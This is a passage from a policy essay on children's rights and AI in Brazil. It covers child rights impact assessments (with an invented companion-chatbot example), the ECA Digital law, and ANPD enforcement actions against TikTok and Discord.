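- **Paragraph 38:** require businesses to "carry out child rights impact assessments and disclose them to the public".
- **Paragraph 39:** require businesses that affect children to follow "the highest standards of ethics, privacy and safety", from design to marketing.

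Paragraph 38 is stricter than paragraph 23, which calls only for states to promote assessments among businesses. Neither specifies what an assessment must contain. Paragraph 23 cites General Comment No. 5 (2003), which distinguishes between predicting a measure's effects and evaluating them afterwards. An AI system needs both because its developer can change it after release.

### An illustration: a companion chatbot

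In this invented example of an assessment, a company plans to release a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, remembers earlier conversations and messages users who have been away. Its terms of service restrict it to adults, but teenagers can install it easily.

The assessors first identify who is likely to use the product. An age limit in the terms of service is no reason to leave teenagers out, because many may use the product anyway. In a US survey that Campagnucci and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion. The assessors also identify users who may be at particular risk, such as isolated or bullied teenagers, and recruit some teenagers to advise on the design.

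The assessors then look for ways the chatbot could affect each right, and match each risk with a change the company can test.

| Right | Possible problem | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The company uses intimate conversations to build an advertising profile | Keep conversations out of advertising, store them briefly and make deletion easy |
| Freedom of thought | The chatbot detects loneliness and uses it to prolong a conversation | Remove messages that make users feel guilty for leaving |
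| Life and development | It responds badly to talk of suicide, or displaces friends | Test crisis conversations, offer human help and switch off unprompted messages |
| Non-discrimination | It misses signs of distress in regional slang | Test each group separately and fix the gaps before release |
| Access to information | Its filters block ordinary questions about puberty | Narrow the filters and test them with real questions |

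In its 2026 answers to a French embassy questionnaire on AI and children, Data Privacy Brasil gives reasons to take the second and third risks seriously. It warns that a chatbot posing as a friend or partner can exploit a child's trust, and that one that always adapts to the user may deprive a child of useful frustration and disagreement. Much of the psychology it cites is older than these chatbots, so the assessors should treat the warnings as hypotheses to test. It recommends safeguards including proportionate age checks, limits on profiling and protective default settings.

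An assessment that reports only a chatbot's average failure rate can hide higher rates for the groups that matter most. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 messages that express distress, 900 in standard Portuguese and 100 in regional slang. The chatbot misses 18 of the standard messages and 8 of those in slang. Its overall failure rate is 2.6 per cent, but it misses 2 per cent of the standard messages and 8 per cent of those in slang, a fourfold difference.

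Reducing one risk can increase another. Alerting parents to every worrying conversation might save one teenager but endanger another whose parents are causing the distress. The Committee notes in paragraph 76 that careless monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline. The assessors might recommend offering human help first and alerting others only when there is an immediate danger to life. They must also be free to conclude that no version of the chatbot is suitable for teenagers. The company would then have to either find an effective way to keep teenagers out or drop the features that make the chatbot unsuitable.

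Before release, the company publishes its test results, the changes it made and those it rejected, with reasons. It leaves out only details that would help someone abuse the product. It also publishes a version that teenagers can understand. The company repeats the tests whenever it changes the underlying model, after any serious incident and at least once a year. Each time, it compares its original predictions with complaints and usage data.

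### Whether assessments and participation can be meaningful

A company that assesses its own product has an incentive to choose easy questions and report good answers. Public authorities can't always be relied on either. The Buenos Aires Ministry of Justice and Security denied that CONARC contained data on minors, although Human Rights Watch found 166 minors in it. If the ministry had written its own impact assessment, it could have recorded the risk to children as zero.

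Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, concluded that city governments in the region were introducing the technology without properly assessing its effects on human rights. Even an imperfect assessment would record what officials knew and what they chose not to test, and a court or a journalist could use that record later.

In paragraph 38, the Committee asks for assessments to be published, which partly addresses the problem of self-serving ones. Publication works best when outsiders can also run their own tests. Silva did so using free services, without any company's cooperation, but he could not see how many pupils had received wrong answers or whether the companies already knew about the problem. An auditor needs access to internal records to find that out. Someone also needs the power to act on the findings. Human Rights Watch asked the city in 2020 to suspend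 its system and assess its impact, but the courts set the binding conditions on restarting it.

Assessors must also be able to question a system's purpose. Campagnucci and colleagues note that suppliers often present facial recognition in Brazilian schools as a way to take attendance. The Committee wants those who monitor children to consider the least intrusive means. If a teacher can call the register in two minutes, assessors should ask why the school needs to scan faces before they ask how accurately the system recognises them.

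Children's participation can be just as empty if a company shows a finished product to a few confident teenagers, photographs the session and changes nothing. Drica Guzzi, a researcher whom Campagnucci and colleagues interviewed, thinks the problem is structural, because society isn't used to taking children seriously as political subjects. She says there are too few participatory methods and places where adults really listen.

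A company can make participation harder to fake by involving children before it decides on the main features, paying for the time and support they need, and publishing what they asked for and how it responded. It should also include children who are usually left out, such as those with disabilities or poor internet access. A teenager could probably explain better than an engineer why an "I missed you" message from the companion chatbot is hard to ignore.

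Children's views still can't settle every question. Some teenagers may want a companion that never disagrees with them, although Data Privacy Brasil counts this constant adaptation to the user among the risks. The Committee wants providers to give children's views due consideration, but that isn't a veto or an endorsement. A company remains responsible for a harmful feature it releases, even if every teenager it consulted liked it.

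## How Brazilian law has taken up these ideas

In April 2024 the children's rights council Conanda adopted Resolution 245 on children's rights in the digital environment. The resolution cites General Comment No. 25 and, like the Comment, treats artificial intelligence as part of that environment. Alana helped draft the resolution.

A council resolution has little force against a company, because under the Constitution only a law can create duties. Advertising and media associations raised this objection in 2014, when Conanda passed a resolution against advertising aimed at children, and said that only Congress could legislate on the subject. Conanda also has no power to fine anyone. Alana's *A internet não foi pensada para crianças e adolescentes*, a leaflet on the ECA Digital, lists Resolution 245 and the General Comment among the earlier protections. It adds that protecting children still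 often fell to families, who had to set privacy controls and report violations without adequate tools.

### How the ECA Digital passed

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced Bill 2628 in 2022. The Senate passed it in 2024, and by August 2025 it was before a committee of the Chamber of Deputies. On 6 August the influencer Felca published a video on the sexualisation of children online. He had opened an Instagram account with no browsing history and found that the app soon recommended sexualised content involving children. Instituto Alana reports that the video had more than 34 million views in four days and credits it with speeding up the bill.

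According to Alana, Henriques wrote to the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, on 11 August and spoke first at a meeting with him two days later. She asked him to favour Bill 2628 over a new bill. This was sound advice, since a new bill would have had to pass both houses, while the Senate had already approved Bill 2628 and only had to consider the Chamber's changes. It is hard to say how much her request influenced Motta, because Felca's video had already put him under pressure to act and many other organisations had worked on the bill.

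The Chamber approved its version on 20 August. The Senate received it on 25 August, and party leaders asked for urgent treatment, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2628, de 2022 (Substitutivo da Câmara dos Deputados)* (2025). Senators passed it two days later. President Lula signed it on 17 September, and the law came into force on 17 March 2026.

### What the law requires

Article 4 of the ECA Digital (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025, official text) comes closest to Henriques's central claim. It names "the absolute prevalence" of children's interests as one of the foundations for their use of digital products. Unlike Article 227 of the Constitution, the ECA Digital expressly applies to companies. But a foundation only guides how judges and regulators interpret the law, and the penalties are for breaching its specific obligations.

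Article 1 covers any digital product or service aimed at children or likely to be accessed by them, wherever the company is based. It describes likely access in three points: children will probably use the product and find it attractive, they can reach it easily, and it poses a significant risk to their privacy, safety or development. The text joins these points with "and", which suggests that a service must meet all three, but it also calls them "situations", which could mean that one is enough. If all three are required, a harmless calculator that pupils like would fall outside the law. Either way, a company can't avoid the law by writing "adults only" in its terms of service. *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (Mozelli, 2026) reports that the ANPD's October 2026 guide also applies the law to some apps meant for adults.

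Three articles require companies to build protection for children into their products "from conception", which is very close to child rights by design. Article 6 requires reasonable measures against exposure to sexual abuse, bullying, self-harm, gambling and other dangers. Article 7 requires products to start with their most protective privacy settings, which users may loosen only after receiving clear information. Article 8 requires default settings that prevent compulsive use. Article 17 also requires parental tools to limit, by default, autoplay, rewards for time spent and notifications that could lead to excessive use. This could cover a companion chatbot's "I missed you" messages.

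Articles 22 and 26 ban profiling children to target commercial advertising at them. Article 22 also bans using emotional analysis and virtual or augmented reality for that purpose, which closely matches the General Comment. Neither article bans all advertising to children. For example, they don't stop a toy company from placing the same advertisement beside a cartoon for every viewer, though the older rules that Alana relies on may still apply.

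Every service within the law's scope must manage the risks that its features pose to children's safety and health. A company that processes children's data, especially for purposes its product doesn't strictly need, must also write a data protection impact report and give it to the regulator on request. Article 31 requires services with more than 1 million registered users under 18 to publish reports twice a year, including the methods and results of their safety and health risk assessments. It also gives academic and journalistic institutions free access to data for research on how products affect children.

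Services that offer pornography or other content illegal for children must verify users' ages at each access and may not rely on users to state their own age. App stores and operating systems must estimate users' ages and be able to send an age signal to apps. Meta favours such signals, but Article 14 makes each app responsible for its own safeguards. Article 24 requires services to link the accounts of children up to 16 to a parent's or guardian's account.

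No article of the law mentions chatbots, but Instituto Alana's leaflet lists them among the products covered. This interpretation is sound, because Article 2 defines a digital product broadly enough to include any internet application or program. The general duties on defaults, self-harm and advertising therefore apply to chatbots. The law expressly mentions artificial intelligence only in Article 17, in a list of default settings for parental supervision tools. The list calls for regular reviews of AI tools with the help of experts, and for a way to switch off non-essential features. This is very little, given how many children use AI. In the 2025 edition of TIC Kids Online Brasil, a national survey cited by Alana, 65 per cent of internet users aged 9 to 17 had used generative AI for purposes that included schoolwork and talking about their emotions.

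### Where the law falls short of General Comment No. 25

| What the Committee asks of states | What the ECA Digital provides |
|---|---|
| Make businesses assess their impact on children's rights and publish the results | Published assessments cover safety and health, and only for the largest services |
| Ban profiling of children for commercial purposes | Bans profiling to target commercial advertising |
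| Ensure that providers consult children when developing products | No such duty |
| Prevent discrimination by automated systems | No specific rule |

Because of the gap on profiling, a video service may still profile a 12-year-old to choose her next video, keep her watching for another hour and earn money from untargeted advertisements. This is the business model that Alana criticises most. Article 17 requires parental tools to include controls over personalised recommendations, including a way to turn them off, but these controls help only if someone uses them.

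The law is also weak on algorithmic discrimination, the subject of Henriques's article with Sampaio. Article 7 forbids using children's data in ways that violate any of their legal rights, which would cover some cases. But errors like those in Silva's tests involve no child's data, so a company could meet every specific duty in the ECA Digital without ever checking for them.

The law may give parents more power to supervise their children than the Committee would accept. Parents must be able to see which adults their child talks to, and the rule on linked accounts makes no exception for a teenager whose parents are violent or would punish him for being gay. The Committee warns that monitoring can keep children from seeking help. But Article 17 requires supervision tools to respect the child's best interests and growing independence, so the ANPD could reduce this problem through its rules.

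### Enforcement by the ANPD

The ANPD began with Apple, Google and Microsoft, which control access to other online services. In June 2026 it started monitoring how they were introducing age checks and age signals, according to TeleSíntese's *ECA Digital* (2026). Later that month it started monitoring 18 sites that receive 98 per cent of pornography traffic in Brazil, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos* (2026). In August it told platforms with more than 1 million users under 18 to publish their reports on child protection, according to Meio News' *ECA Digital*.

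ANPD's largest fine in these cases came under the older LGPD. On 25 August, the agency announced a R$153.7 million fine against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for five violations (ANPD, 2026). It found that TikTok had processed children's data without a valid legal basis, both when children registered and when they watched videos without an account. It also ordered ByteDance to delete the unlawfully collected data. The company could appeal to the agency's board.

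ByteDance also agreed to a compliance plan. TikTok must give users under 16 the strictest privacy settings, which they can loosen only with a guardian's permission. People without an account will see no advertisements and only content suitable for all ages. Henriques argues for design changes of this kind, and the ANPD obtained them without adopting her view that legitimate interest can never justify processing a child's data. The board approved the plan on condition that TikTok also follow the ECA Digital's timetable for age checks. At that point the agency had not yet published its full guide to carrying them out.

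The maximum fine under the ECA Digital is unclear. Article 35 allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil or, if it has none, R$10 to R$1,000 per registered user. It also sets a limit of R$50 million per infringement, which may apply to both kinds of fine or only to the second. For a group that earns R$5 billion a year in Brazil, the maximum would be R$50 million if the limit applies to both, and R$500 million if it applies only to the second.

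### The Discord case

The most disputed use of the new law concerns Discord, a chat service popular with teenagers. On 7 August the ANPD opened an investigation after a 13-year-old girl's suicide was streamed live on the platform in July, Agência Brasil (2026) reported in *Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados investiga plataforma Discord*. The agency was examining whether Discord had failed in its duty to prevent and reduce children's exposure to self-harm and suicide. It soon ordered the company to switch off live streaming in Brazil within three working days and not to restore it without permission, according to Correio do Povo's *ANPD determina que Discord suspenda transmissões ao vivo no Brasil*.

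Discord first replied that it could not meet the deadline and asked the agency to withdraw the order (Jornal de Brasília, *Discord diz que não consegue cumprir prazo da ANPD*, 2026). Later that month it appealed, saying that it had complied, and it proposed a compliance plan in place of the suspension (Maffi, *Discord recorre da suspensão de lives pela ANPD*, 2026). The request was not unreasonable, since the ANPD accepted such a plan from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, the same week. However, the Discord order was meant to prevent another death, not to punish past conduct as the TikTok fine did.

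Discord also accused the agency of changing its criterion after imposing the suspension. Discord's main objection concerned end-to-end encryption, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Discord diz que ANPD mudou critério usado para suspender lives* (2026). This encryption prevents anyone outside a conversation, including the company, from seeing or hearing it. It protects a teenager talking to friends, but it also hides abuse from moderators. A company that can't watch a stream can still act on users' reports, restrict who may join, or keep the feature away from children. Whether a complete suspension was necessary should depend on how much protection these measures would actually give.

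Civil society groups defended the order, according to Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD suspende lives do Discord após caso envolvendo adolescente* (2026). In November the ANPD rejected Discord's appeal. Iagê Miola, the director in charge of the case, did not accept that the suspension rested on a single episode, according to Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD rejeita recurso do Discord e mantém suspensão de transmissões ao vivo* (2026). In a March 2025 interview quoted by Instituto Alana, Vanessa Cavalieri, a juvenile court judge in Rio de Janeiro, had already described a Discord community of more than a thousand adolescents who picked out emotionally fragile girls and coerced them into sexual acts. Her account shows that the danger was known, but it can't show how common such cases are because a judge sees the worst ones.

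In *O caso Discord e o teatro de segurança da ANPD*, Haikal and Becker (2026) call the agency's action "security theatre". They question the agency's legal power to take it, its proportionality and its effect on competition. The objection about legal power is serious. Article 35 allows the ANPD to issue warnings and fines, but leaves the temporary suspension of a company's activities to the courts. The agency's best answer is that the order was a precaution, not a penalty. Brazilian administrative law allows urgent precautions when there is an imminent risk, and the order affected one feature, not the whole service. That answer becomes less convincing the longer the order lasts, and by early December it had lasted more than three months.

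### Other objections to the law

Some opposition deputies called the ECA Digital a form of censorship. Their best evidence is Article 29, which requires a service to remove content that violates children's rights once a victim, a prosecutor or a children's rights organisation reports it, without waiting for a court order. The categories of content it covers are broad and include harassment and unfair advertising. Companies have a reason to remove too much, because they risk a fine for leaving harmful content up but risk little for removing a lawful post.

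The law has several safeguards against this. A report must identify the content and the person reporting it, and journalism is exempt. Users can appeal against a removal, and services must act against people who misuse the reporting system. Articles 34 and 37 forbid regulations that lead to mass surveillance or violate free expression. These safeguards answer the charge that the law gives the government a general power to censor. They don't guarantee that a hurried moderator will tell sex education from pornography. The reports that services publish would be more useful if they had to include the number of successful appeals.

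Critics also worried that the government could control the regulator. The law requires the regulator to be an autonomous body that follows the decision-making rules for Brazil's regulatory agencies. When Lula signed it, he also issued a provisional measure that turned the ANPD into such an agency, with a larger budget and a specialist career service recruited by public examination, according to O Popular. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, welcome the change because it makes the agency better able to enforce the law. The president still nominates its directors, but the Senate must confirm them and they serve fixed terms. A remaining weakness is that the ANPD hears the first appeal against its own decisions, as it did with Discord, so companies must go to court for an independent review.

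The privacy objection to age checks is partly right. A pornography site that keeps children out must check adults too, and a leak could expose the adults' sexual interests. Article 13 forbids any other use of data collected to verify the ages of "children and adolescents", but does not mention adults, who must rely on the LGPD's general rules. The ANPD could reduce the risk by favouring the cryptographic proofs of age that Coalizão Direitos na Rede supports.

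Article 39 adjusts many duties to a company's size, number of users and influence over content. These include removing content, offering parental tools and publishing reports, but not protective defaults, age checks or linked accounts. A two-person game studio whose game attracts children must therefore meet those last three duties in full. The ANPD must consider differences in risk and business model when it enforces them, which gives small companies some relief but less certainty than a written exemption. This strict approach is easy to defend for protective defaults, because a child's data is no safer with a small company, but harder to justify for linked accounts, which could cost a small studio more to build than the game earns.

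### The AI bill

Brazil's proposed general law on AI, Bill 2338 of 2023, grew out of a draft by a commission of jurists. Alana made a submission to the commission in 2022, but this doesn't show that it influenced the draft. The Senate passed an amended version of the bill in December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber took it up the following year, but it has not yet become law. Alana presented its case to the Chamber in July 2025.

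The Senate's version would ban AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways or make it possible to produce sexual abuse images of children. It would treat AI as high-risk when it plays a decisive part in admitting students or assessing their progress, and would require an algorithmic impact assessment for such systems. It would also give people affected by AI a right to have discriminatory bias corrected. These rules would fill some gaps in the ECA Digital. A system like the one that calculated A-level grades in England in 2020 would need an impact assessment in Brazil, even if no child used it directly.

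The bill would do less about the AI products that children choose for themselves. The Senate's text does not automatically classify a companion chatbot, or a homework assistant that only answers questions, as high-risk, so their developers could avoid the full impact assessment unless the authorities extended the list of high-risk systems. An amendment could close this gap by requiring a child rights impact assessment for any AI system that children are likely to use, which is the test the ECA Digital already applies to decide what it covers.
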